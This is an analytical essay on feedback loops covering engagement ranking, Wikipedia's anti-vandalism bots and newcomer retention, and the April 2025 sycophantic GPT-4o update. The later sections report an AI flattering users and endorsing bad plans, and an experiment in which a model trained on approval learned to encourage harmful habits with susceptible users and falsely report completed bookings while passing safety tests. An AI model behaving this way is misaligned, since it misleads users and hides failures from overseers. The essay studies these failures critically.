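The creator's next posts depend on the new state, users respond to them, and the recommender learns from those responses. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, creators move towards emotional or sensational formats known to attract engagement, and those who do well early get more exposure, which makes it harder for newcomers to be noticed. The speed of both effects depends on f, which someone would have to estimate from the behaviour of real creators. Such field evidence is scarce, and the complaints after Facebook's change are still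 among the clearest examples.

### The users' tastes explanation

Perhaps people like provocative material and would reward it on any platform. The best evidence for this comes from *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025). The researchers examined nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on seven platforms that included X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Mastodon. They rated each site's quality using the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each post only with others by the same user, to avoid comparing popular accounts with obscure ones.

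On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites received more likes and shares. The gap between the lowest- and highest-quality sites was about 7%. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows the newest posts first, so engagement ranking can't be the whole cause. On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but that relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with likes and shares.

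This seriously challenges the claim that ranking is responsible. But the study concerns the quality of news sites, and a reputable newspaper can publish an infuriating article. The pattern also came more from low engagement with well-known outlets such as the New York Times than from unusually high engagement with low-quality ones. Mastodon's users may have learnt their habits on ranked platforms before they joined.

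Tastes and ranking can also reinforce each other. Suppose 10% of links on a platform go to low-quality sites, those links earn 7% more engagement than others, and every month users shift what they share in proportion to the engagement each type receives. The ratio of low- to high-quality links would rise by 7% a month. Without ranking, low-quality links would make up 20% of the total after one year and 87% after five. If ranking doubled the advantage to 14%, they would reach 35% in the first year.

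Real platforms don't change this fast. Mosleh and colleagues found that high-quality news is still far more common than low-quality news and gets much more engagement in total. So most people who share news must care about more than likes, such as whether the story is true or what their colleagues would think. These concerns would also limit how much ranking changes what they post.

What people respond to may also differ from what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional tweets hostile to the other political side, and that users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. In February 2023, the researchers had collected ten tweets from the ranked feed and ten from the newest-first feed for each of 806 users, and asked the users whether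 they wanted to see tweets like each one. The ranking satisfied users' tastes if "tastes" means what they click on, but engagement may be a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection.

Politics in general has become angrier as well. *The Rise of Anger* (2026) reports that the share of policy-related sentences expressing anger in American voters' tweets rose by 35% between 2013 and 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Emotions and policy views* (Algan, Stantcheva and colleagues, 2025), dates the sharp rise from 2016. Twitter introduced its ranked feed that year, but Trump also won his first presidential election. Anger in speeches on the floor of Congress has reached its highest level in a century and a half, and no feed ranks those speeches, although some politicians may now give them with online clips in mind. *The better algorithms of our nature* (Stafford) adds that the tweets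 could have become angrier because calm people left or because those who stayed changed, and that only data on the same people over time can show which happened.

### Separating tastes from ranking

The likes on a post are the product of two quantities:

likes = views × likes per view

Users' tastes mainly affect likes per view, while ranking mainly affects views. A platform could record both for each kind of post to see which gives provocative posts their advantage. But ranking can also raise likes per view by showing a post to the people most likely to enjoy it. Showing posts to a small random sample of readers, regardless of predicted engagement, would correct for that.

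This would explain why provocative posts do well, but to learn whether ranking changes what people write, a platform would have to randomise posters instead of readers. It could choose some accounts at random and, for six months or more, ignore predicted engagement when placing their posts in anyone's feed. These accounts should gradually become milder than the rest if people learn from ranking to be provocative, whereas both groups should keep writing in much the same way if tastes explain everything. New accounts would be the most informative, since the Twitter data suggest that people learn most at the start.

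Posters also copy one another, so accounts outside the chosen group might change too and hide part of the effect. Assigning whole communities rather than individual accounts would reduce this problem. Mastodon, for example, consists of separate servers, and Mosleh and colleagues collected posts from 345 that had at least 1,000 users each. Researchers could introduce engagement ranking on a random half of the servers that agreed to take part, though posts also travel between servers.

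X may already have created a rougher test by changing its reply predictor in July 2026. If the old weight on replies had been encouraging ragebait, accounts that relied on angry replies should have lost views soon after the change and posted less ragebait over the following months. If they lost views but kept posting as before, that would count against the idea that people learn from ranking what to write. The test would need a comparison group, because the change came four months before the American midterm elections, when political posts would probably have become angrier anyway.

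## Wikipedia's vandalism filters and the loss of newcomers

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers can follow its volunteer contributors from their first edit to their last, which outsiders can rarely do on X or Facebook. Of these cases, Wikipedia has the clearest measured change in who participates. During 2006, well-meaning newcomers to the English edition became much less likely to stay.

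### The tools against vandalism

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that English Wikipedia grew from hundreds of active editors (registered users who make at least five edits a month) in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began to shrink. Edits appeared immediately, so as the site grew, readers saw more jokes, insults and falsehoods. In 2006 a group of vandals added references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia. An administrator called Tawker responded with a bot, a program that automatically detected such edits using simple text patterns and undid them.

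More capable tools followed, including ClueBot NG, which started work in late 2010 and uses machine learning to detect vandalism. By 2012 it was undoing more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. It catches only blatant cases, so volunteers called patrollers deal with the rest, often using software that speeds up the work. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's pages for removing a person's latest changes to an article and sending them a prewritten warning. Huggle shows suspicious edits one after another, and the patroller approves or rejects each with a single click. By mid-2008, 75% of new users were getting their first message from a bot or a tool of this kind.

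### Why each rejection made sense

The people who built and used these tools wanted to remove damage quickly with little volunteer time, and by that measure the tools were very successful. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, estimate that a patroller checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours to review one day's 290,000 edits across all languages. A reasonably good model can set aside the safest 90% and leave almost all the blatant vandalism in the remaining 10%, which would take 48 hours to review.

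A patroller who saw a newcomer add a contentious, unsourced claim to a living politician's biography could spend ten minutes finding a source and rewriting the sentence, or reject the edit with one click. Wikipedia had tightened its rules after a libel scandal, and its policy required editors to remove such claims immediately. Rejecting the edit therefore followed the policy and protected the politician, and the newcomer could always try again. Wikipedia also had plenty of contributors, so losing a few good edits seemed acceptable.

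The filters did not measure whether newcomers came back. Wikipedia's custom was that people whose edits had been undone should discuss the matter on the article's talk page. When newcomers did so, editors who had rejected the edit by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, and Twinkle users replied 53% of the time on average. Huggle users replied only 7% of the time. Bots never replied, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had undone their work.

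### Who counted as a desirable newcomer

Lower retention would be good news if the people leaving were vandals. Halfaker and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and judged their intentions. Two researchers and three volunteer Wikipedians read each newcomer's first edit session, a run of edits less than an hour apart, without seeing its date. They sorted the newcomers into four categories:

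- vandal, who meant to harm or offend
- bad faith, who did damage for fun
- good faith, who tried to help but didn't succeed
- golden, who made a valuable contribution

The coders often disagreed about the exact category, but when the researchers merged the categories into two, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's rating. "Desirable newcomers" are those in the good-faith and golden categories.

A newcomer counted as surviving if they edited between two and six months after their first session. The six-month limit makes the years comparable, since someone who joined in 2003 would otherwise have had far longer to return than someone who joined in 2010.

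| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit undone in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Newcomer survival did not recover in the later years of the data. Among desirable newcomers whose edits were undone, the share rejected with a bot or tool rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010.

These percentages are based on only about 80 desirable newcomers in each half-year. Roughly 20 survived in the first period and 9 in the second, so the 95% range for the fall is about 2 to 26 percentage points. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because survival stayed low, but its size is uncertain.

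### Rejection and the odds of survival

The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor is related to the odds of survival when the others stay the same. If *p* is the chance of surviving, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is a fact about the newcomer, such as whether someone undid their edit, and each *b* is its estimated effect. The model also included the year and the number of edits in the first session. In the table, the figure in brackets is the number by which each factor multiplies the odds.

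| Factor | All newcomers (100,000) | Desirable newcomers (1,708) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit undone | −0.68 (0.51) | −0.50 (0.61) |
| Further effect if undone with a bot or tool | −0.67 (0.51) | −2.16 (0.12) |
| Work deleted along with its article | −1.45 (0.23) | −0.80 (0.45) |
| Received a message from another editor | 0.54 (1.72) | 0.68 (1.97) |

At the survival rate of early 2006, having an edit undone by hand would lower a desirable newcomer's chance of staying from about 26% to 18%. If rejection is the cause, Wikipedia lost about one lasting contributor for every twelve such rejections, which no patroller could have noticed from their own work.

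The evidence on tools is weaker. For desirable newcomers, the 95% range for the further effect runs from −4.3 to about zero, so it could be severe or negligible. The estimate for all newcomers is much more precise, but that group includes vandals, who may never have intended to stay. The benefit of messages is also doubtful, because people who keep editing have more opportunities to receive them.

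Rejection in the first session also explains only a small part of the fall in survival. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit undone rose by 12 points. Even if rejection always drove people away for good, that rise would have reduced survival only from 25.6% to about 22%. If each rejection had the effect estimated for rejections by hand, survival would have fallen by about one point, but it actually fell by nearly 14. The rest could have come from deleted articles, later rejections, unfriendly warnings, more complicated rules or something outside Wikipedia.

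Newcomer survival had already halved by early 2007, when tools were only beginning to reject desirable newcomers and ClueBot NG did not yet exist. The filters may have helped keep survival low, but they probably didn't cause most of the original drop.

### Worse newcomers, a finished encyclopedia or harder rules

The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. Survival among desirable newcomers halved after that fall, so a growing number of vandals can't explain the drop in survival. The coding could still have missed a loss of commitment, since someone who adds one good fact and never plans to return counts as golden.

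Another theory is that the encyclopedia was nearly complete, which left less for newcomers to do. Halfaker and colleagues reply that only 0.36% of articles had Wikipedia's "good" rating. They also report some evidence for the theory: newcomers in 2009 edited articles four times as long as those edited by newcomers in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Benjamin Mako Hill, who studies volunteer-written websites at the University of Washington, dismisses the theory. He said in an interview for *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025) that attempts to contribute to such sites keep increasing even after the amount of new content starts to fall.

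Wikipedia's rules had also become harder to change. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Changes to existing policy pages became more likely to be rejected, especially when newer editors made them. As in the retention models, people who left no longer influenced how the service developed, and on Wikipedia they also lost their say over its rules. The difficulty of changing the rules is a plausible reason why few newcomers stayed, but the researchers did not test this.

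### The same pattern on other wikis

A study of one website can't separate the effects of the site's age from those of outside events, and Facebook and smartphones were spreading just as Wikipedia began to shrink. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, therefore repeated much of the analysis on large wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), many of them about games and popular culture. The number of wikis is 769 in Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) and 740 in The Signpost (2020).

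The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. Because the wikis started at different times, Facebook's growth is unlikely to explain all the declines. Newcomers whose first edits were undone were again less likely to keep editing, and the estimated effect was very close to Wikipedia's −0.68.

Few of these wikis used bots to reject edits, so the researchers couldn't measure whether bots did further harm. But this also means a community can decline without automated filters. Rejection was much rarer than on Wikipedia and stayed level for most of a wiki's life. It rose again in the fourth year, when the number of active editors was already tending to fall, so rejection may be partly a symptom of decline. The researchers did not judge newcomers' intentions, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions from the study.

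### Who could have noticed

By the end of 2007, anyone could have calculated from public records how many of that spring's newcomers were still editing. Halfaker and colleagues published their results five years after the fall in newcomer survival. The number of active editors was a worse warning sign, because it was still growing during 2006 while survival fell. Survival is therefore a useful measure of drift, although it takes six months to observe and someone has to judge which newcomers were worth keeping.

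Any single rejection is hard to fault, and nobody made one large decision to put speed before newcomers. In this respect Wikipedia's editors were more like Kahn's railway travellers than like Facebook's managers. Volunteers can write and install tools without asking the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the servers. Those with the skill and time to do so were mostly interested in fighting vandalism, so tools for mentoring came much later.

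The slow response after the research appeared is easier to criticise. Halfaker and Geiger wrote that the quality control processes remained "largely unchanged", despite efforts to make newcomers more welcome. Removing the filters would have exposed readers to more vandalism, but the community could have changed how the tools treated well-meant mistakes.

Other communities have overlooked the same loss. Joseph describes a fan site whose manager was proud of its new barriers to unwanted content. Hill's team found that the barriers had stopped more than 70% of bad contributions, but nobody in the community had realised that they had also reduced good ones by 20% to 40%.

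### ORES and the effect of a flag

Around 2015, a team at the Wikimedia Foundation launched ORES, a service that scores edits for other tools. It estimates separately whether an edit is damaging and whether its author meant well, so a tool can treat a clumsy newcomer differently from a vandal. This distinction is useful because the service makes mistakes. Of 19,445 labelled edits, the English model marked 1,125 as damaging, but 713 of those were fine.

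TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied what patrollers did with the scores on 23 language editions. The interface puts a coloured flag on an edit when its score passes a set threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost equally likely to be damaging, so a sudden jump in rejections there is the effect of the flag. These are the estimates for the lowest flag, "maybe damaging":

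| Author of the edit | Chance of rejection just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Registered, without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flag narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors, because patrollers caught more of the registered editors' doubtful edits. But most committed editors create a user page (profile) early on, so registered editors without one tend to be new. The flag roughly tripled the chance that their edits would be rejected. That increase applies only to edits near the threshold, and the interface hides this flag unless a patroller turns it on.

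The researchers also checked how often a third editor reversed a rejection, which would suggest the rejection was unfair. For people without user pages, the flags made no detectable difference to this rate. This is mildly reassuring, though the test counts an unfair rejection as fair if nobody reverses it. The researchers did not track whether people whose edits were flagged stayed.

In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues present a successor to ORES that covers 47 languages. They report that it is more accurate and less biased against some groups of contributors. To reduce bias, they trained one version only on edits by anonymous users, so it couldn't learn to treat anonymity itself as suspicious.

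However, the new model learns to predict which edits people undid in the first half of 2022. Where patrollers used ORES, its flags led them to undo some of those edits. The new model may therefore repeat some of ORES's mistakes, through the same feedback loop as the bank that trained its model on defaults caused by its own interest rates. ORES was less prone to this because it learned partly from volunteers who labelled edits without seeing who had made them.

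### Help for newcomers

Wikipedians and the Foundation also tried to improve retention directly. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) reviews several randomised trials. Invitations to the Teahouse, a friendly place to ask questions, made newcomers more likely to continue editing. On German Wikipedia, 42% of newcomers who received an award with no monetary value were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who didn't. A game-style tutorial had no significant effect on later contributions.

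The largest trial, reported in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023), tested a homepage that suggests easy tasks to new users. It included about 244,000 newcomers on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. The homepage raised the share who made a first lasting edit by less than one percentage point and had no detectable effect on retention. It also discouraged people who were in the middle of an edit when they registered, apparently because the invitation to the homepage distracted them. The designers have since delayed the invitation until those users finish.

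English Wikipedia now gives every new account a volunteer mentor, and since February 2025 all new users have been able to see how to contact theirs. Zhou and colleagues compared newcomers who got a reply to their first question with similar newcomers who didn't. About 22% of those who got a reply edited an article in the next 14 days, against an estimated 20% without one. The difference was about half as large when the 14 days started at the same moment for both groups. Replies helped most when the question was about rules or came from someone who had already edited, and had no detectable effect on people who didn't know what to work on. About a quarter of all questions got no answer.

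### Editor numbers and retention in 2025 and 2026

Halfaker and Geiger give an average of 66,000 active editors a month on English Wikipedia in 2019. This is more than the 2007 peak, but it is poor evidence of a recovery, because the 2007 figure covers only registered editors and the 2019 figure may include others. The mentoring data run to April 2026 and follow newcomers for up to a year, but they can't show whether survival has risen from 11.7%, because they cover only newcomers keen enough to ask a question.

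Hill told Joseph in 2025 that Wikipedia was beginning to lose readers as search engines placed AI answers above its articles. New editors usually start as readers, so fewer people may arrive to replace those who leave. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copyediting one's own text and for translation. The ban gives patrollers another good reason to reject newcomers' work, including work by some who meant well. Six months have now passed since people joined that spring, so researchers could repeat the 2012 method on them and on people who joined a year earlier.

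## ChatGPT's turn to flattery in April 2025

OpenAI measures whether people return to ChatGPT, something the builders of Wikipedia's filters did not do for newcomers. In April 2025, that measure helped a flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, pass its launch tests. The updated model praised weak ideas, encouraged impulsive plans and agreed with people who were angry or mistaken, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

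OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two reports on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

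### What went into the update

OpenAI's longer report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model that has learnt from a large body of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff often test many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model.

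The April changes included better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

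A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay on how AI companies train chatbots, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks it. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote a question also rates the answer. Paid raters, by contrast, have no savings or pride at stake when they judge a stranger's business plan.

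### How a useful signal can change the winner

Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a cereal café, and the model can give one of three answers. Let *m* be an answer's score from the main reward signal and *t* its score from the thumbs signal, which has a weight of 0.3. Let *c* be the effect of the update's other changes, which adds 0.10 to the flattering answer and nothing to the others. The total reward is

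m + 0.3t + c

| Answer | m | t | m + 0.3t | m + c | m + 0.3t + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Misreads the question | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The thumbs signal helps by raising the candid answer's lead over the one that misreads the question from 0.05 to 0.17. It also reduces the candid answer's lead over the flattering one from 0.20 to 0.08. The candid answer still wins with the thumbs signal alone or the other changes alone, so a team that tested each change separately would have seen it win every time. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.02, although nobody has lowered the main signal's weight.

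The scores and weights are invented, but they show how each change can pass its own test while the combination fails. Training increases the effect of the 0.02 margin by repeatedly making the winning kind of answer more common. Lambert argues that a model trained on several rewards will improve on whichever is easiest to raise. Praise fits that description because a model can add it to any answer without knowing more about the subject.

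### Testing approval with approval

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It checks for dangerous answers, asks experienced staff to talk to the model, and runs a small A/B test. The April update did well on the question sets, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

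The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly on the same thing. If flattery had increased the reward in training, it would probably improve the test results too. The test could show that the training had worked, but it offered little independent evidence that the answers were better.

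Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful by intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

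This seems to conflict with Lambert's report that people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies don't have user retention "remotely on their radar". Both accounts can be accurate, because the trainers may care only about helpful answers while the people who choose among their models look at return rates. The choice then favours versions that bring people back, whatever the reason, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured learners that had made their own situation easier.

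### Was the launch wrong?

Adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was a reasonable experiment, as were the other changes, since each had tested well. The launch is harder to justify, because some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the update's good scores and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

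Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. A company may check from about a hundred to several hundred signals before a release. New models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and engineers are uncomfortable overruling measurements because of a feeling. A vague complaint about tone would be a weak reason to discard months of work.

But the warning may have been more specific than that. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

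Even by OpenAI's own account, the company knew enough to investigate further before the launch. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. As Fortune pointed out, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but hadn't made them part of the launch process. The launch was wrong by the standard used here, because OpenAI could easily have obtained the missing information before deciding.

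OpenAI could have tested for flattery quickly. Staff could have written 400 questions in which someone proposes a bad plan, then counted how often each version of the model endorsed the plan. If the old version had endorsed 40% of the plans and the new one 55%, the 15-point difference would have had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. Unlike the losses in the 200 small launches, this change was large enough for the public to notice within two days, so OpenAI needed only a way to count it.

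To make a better decision, OpenAI would also have needed someone with the authority to delay the launch until the results were in, and ratings from people other than the user who asked the question. A longer A/B test might have helped too. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone who enjoys a compliment at first may find compliments irritating after a few days of frequent praise.

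The A/B test was a problem because it compared HH with the current version, called GG internally, and so measured only the flattery that HH added. OpenAI later returned to GG, which dated from late March, and described its answers as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions, and Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. In March, he and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The choice of baseline is the part of the story that most resembles drift, since each comparison started from wherever the last update had left the model.

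OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. A flattering model therefore remained the default until August, with an adjusted system prompt that OpenAI later acknowledged had less effect than retraining would. A fair judgement of that decision would depend on how much more GG flattered people than the version before it, and how much usefulness OpenAI would have lost by going back further.

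### Models that learned whom to mislead

OpenAI names the thumbs signal as one probable cause among several. An earlier experiment shows what can happen when approval is the only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on each round of ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

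The researchers used four settings. In the first, users discussed a harmful habit or urge with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In the second, users asked for advice before trying something risky. The third involved political questions. In the fourth, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure.

The model started out well behaved in nearly all cases. When the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, it learned that behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told customers that it had made bookings when it hadn't.

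The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged the habit only with them.

Simple arithmetic explains why this pays. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice, while only 20% approve of encouragement. Among susceptible users, 30% approve of honest advice and 90% of encouragement. The average approval under each policy is:

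- honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214
- encouraging only with the susceptible: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

The third policy raises approval by 1.2 percentage points. In an A/B test, this would look like a modest improvement for everybody.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. The model scored the same on them after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but this did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the public test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings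 and began talking customers out of their trips instead.

The simulation made targeting easier to learn than it would be in practice. The researchers created the susceptible users, decided what those users would reward, and described their personalities in the conversation. The results held when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, but real people give fewer clues. OpenAI also combined thumbs ratings with other rewards, so its training gave less incentive for such extreme behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeting, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

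The concern about small groups is realistic, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many might have been ill without ChatGPT, and neither figure shows how much harm the chatbot caused. But even serious harm to a group that small would not show up in an average over all users.

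### What flattering advice does to ordinary users

Flattery can also affect people who are not especially vulnerable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 percentage points more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

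Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't, and each person discussed a conflict from their own life with it for eight turns. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

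| | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, same scale | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are the differences between people who got supportive replies and people who got critical ones. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect when people already have firm opinions about what happened. The effects did not detectably depend on whether a reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

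Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and, in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, were about 13% more willing to use it again. This was partly because approval is pleasant, but people also failed to recognise the flattery. They often described a chatbot that merely agreed with them as "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger among those who saw it as objective. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. An operator that relied on ratings or return visits would have concluded that the flattering chatbot was better.

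The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. They compared approval only with disapproval because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The experiments also can't show whether talking to a flattering chatbot is worse than talking to nobody.

### Does flattery push people further?

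Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that second comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 people each completed ten decision tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

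The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. If people had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, the gap would have widened, which is what 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

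This is probably because even a flattering adviser passes on useful information. The ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and people's choices moved closer together when it gave more facts and more opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to discount the praise. But the more flattering chatbot removed the benefit.

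These findings can be reconciled with Cheng's. The tasks in this experiment were mostly about money and numbers, where a fact can change someone's mind and being wrong is not embarrassing. When a user asks about a quarrel with their sister, the user supplies all the facts, and the chatbot can add little except a judgement. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore be helpful with a person's pension but not with a family argument.

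The two studies' findings about what users want also seem to conflict. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the last difference could be due to chance. But their experiment compared a lot of flattery with a moderate amount, whereas Cheng's participants got either approval or criticism. Together the results suggest that people like some flattery and get tired of too much. This would fit the complaints about HH, but it doesn't explain why people in OpenAI's A/B test liked that version. They may have seen too little of it to get tired of it, or the people who complained online may have been unusual.

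### Where the agreement comes from

If users' approval rewards flattery, data on people's preferences should show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked this in three public datasets in which people chose between answers. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Agreement was also often appropriate, for example when the user was right.

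This weakens the simple theory that people always reward flattery, but the exceptions matter for ChatGPT. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the figure was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers in an open ranking of models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries that researchers designed to study differences in values. People who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT are probably more like Chatbot Arena's voters than Community Alignment's annotators. The contrast supports Schulman's suspicion about people who rate answers to their own questions, but it doesn't prove it, because the datasets differ in other ways too.

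Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversation history that revealed a user's personality also increased it, even when the history belonged to somebody else, while a long, neutral text reduced it slightly. This is stronger evidence about personal context than OpenAI had in 2025, when it reported only that memory made flattery worse in some cases. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test with no user profile and then behave worse for customers whose details it remembers.

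### New checks and a new reward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to the assessments of staff who try out a model, and sometimes let volunteers test an update before release. It also promised to announce small updates. It had released the April update with little explanation because it expected the change to be subtle.

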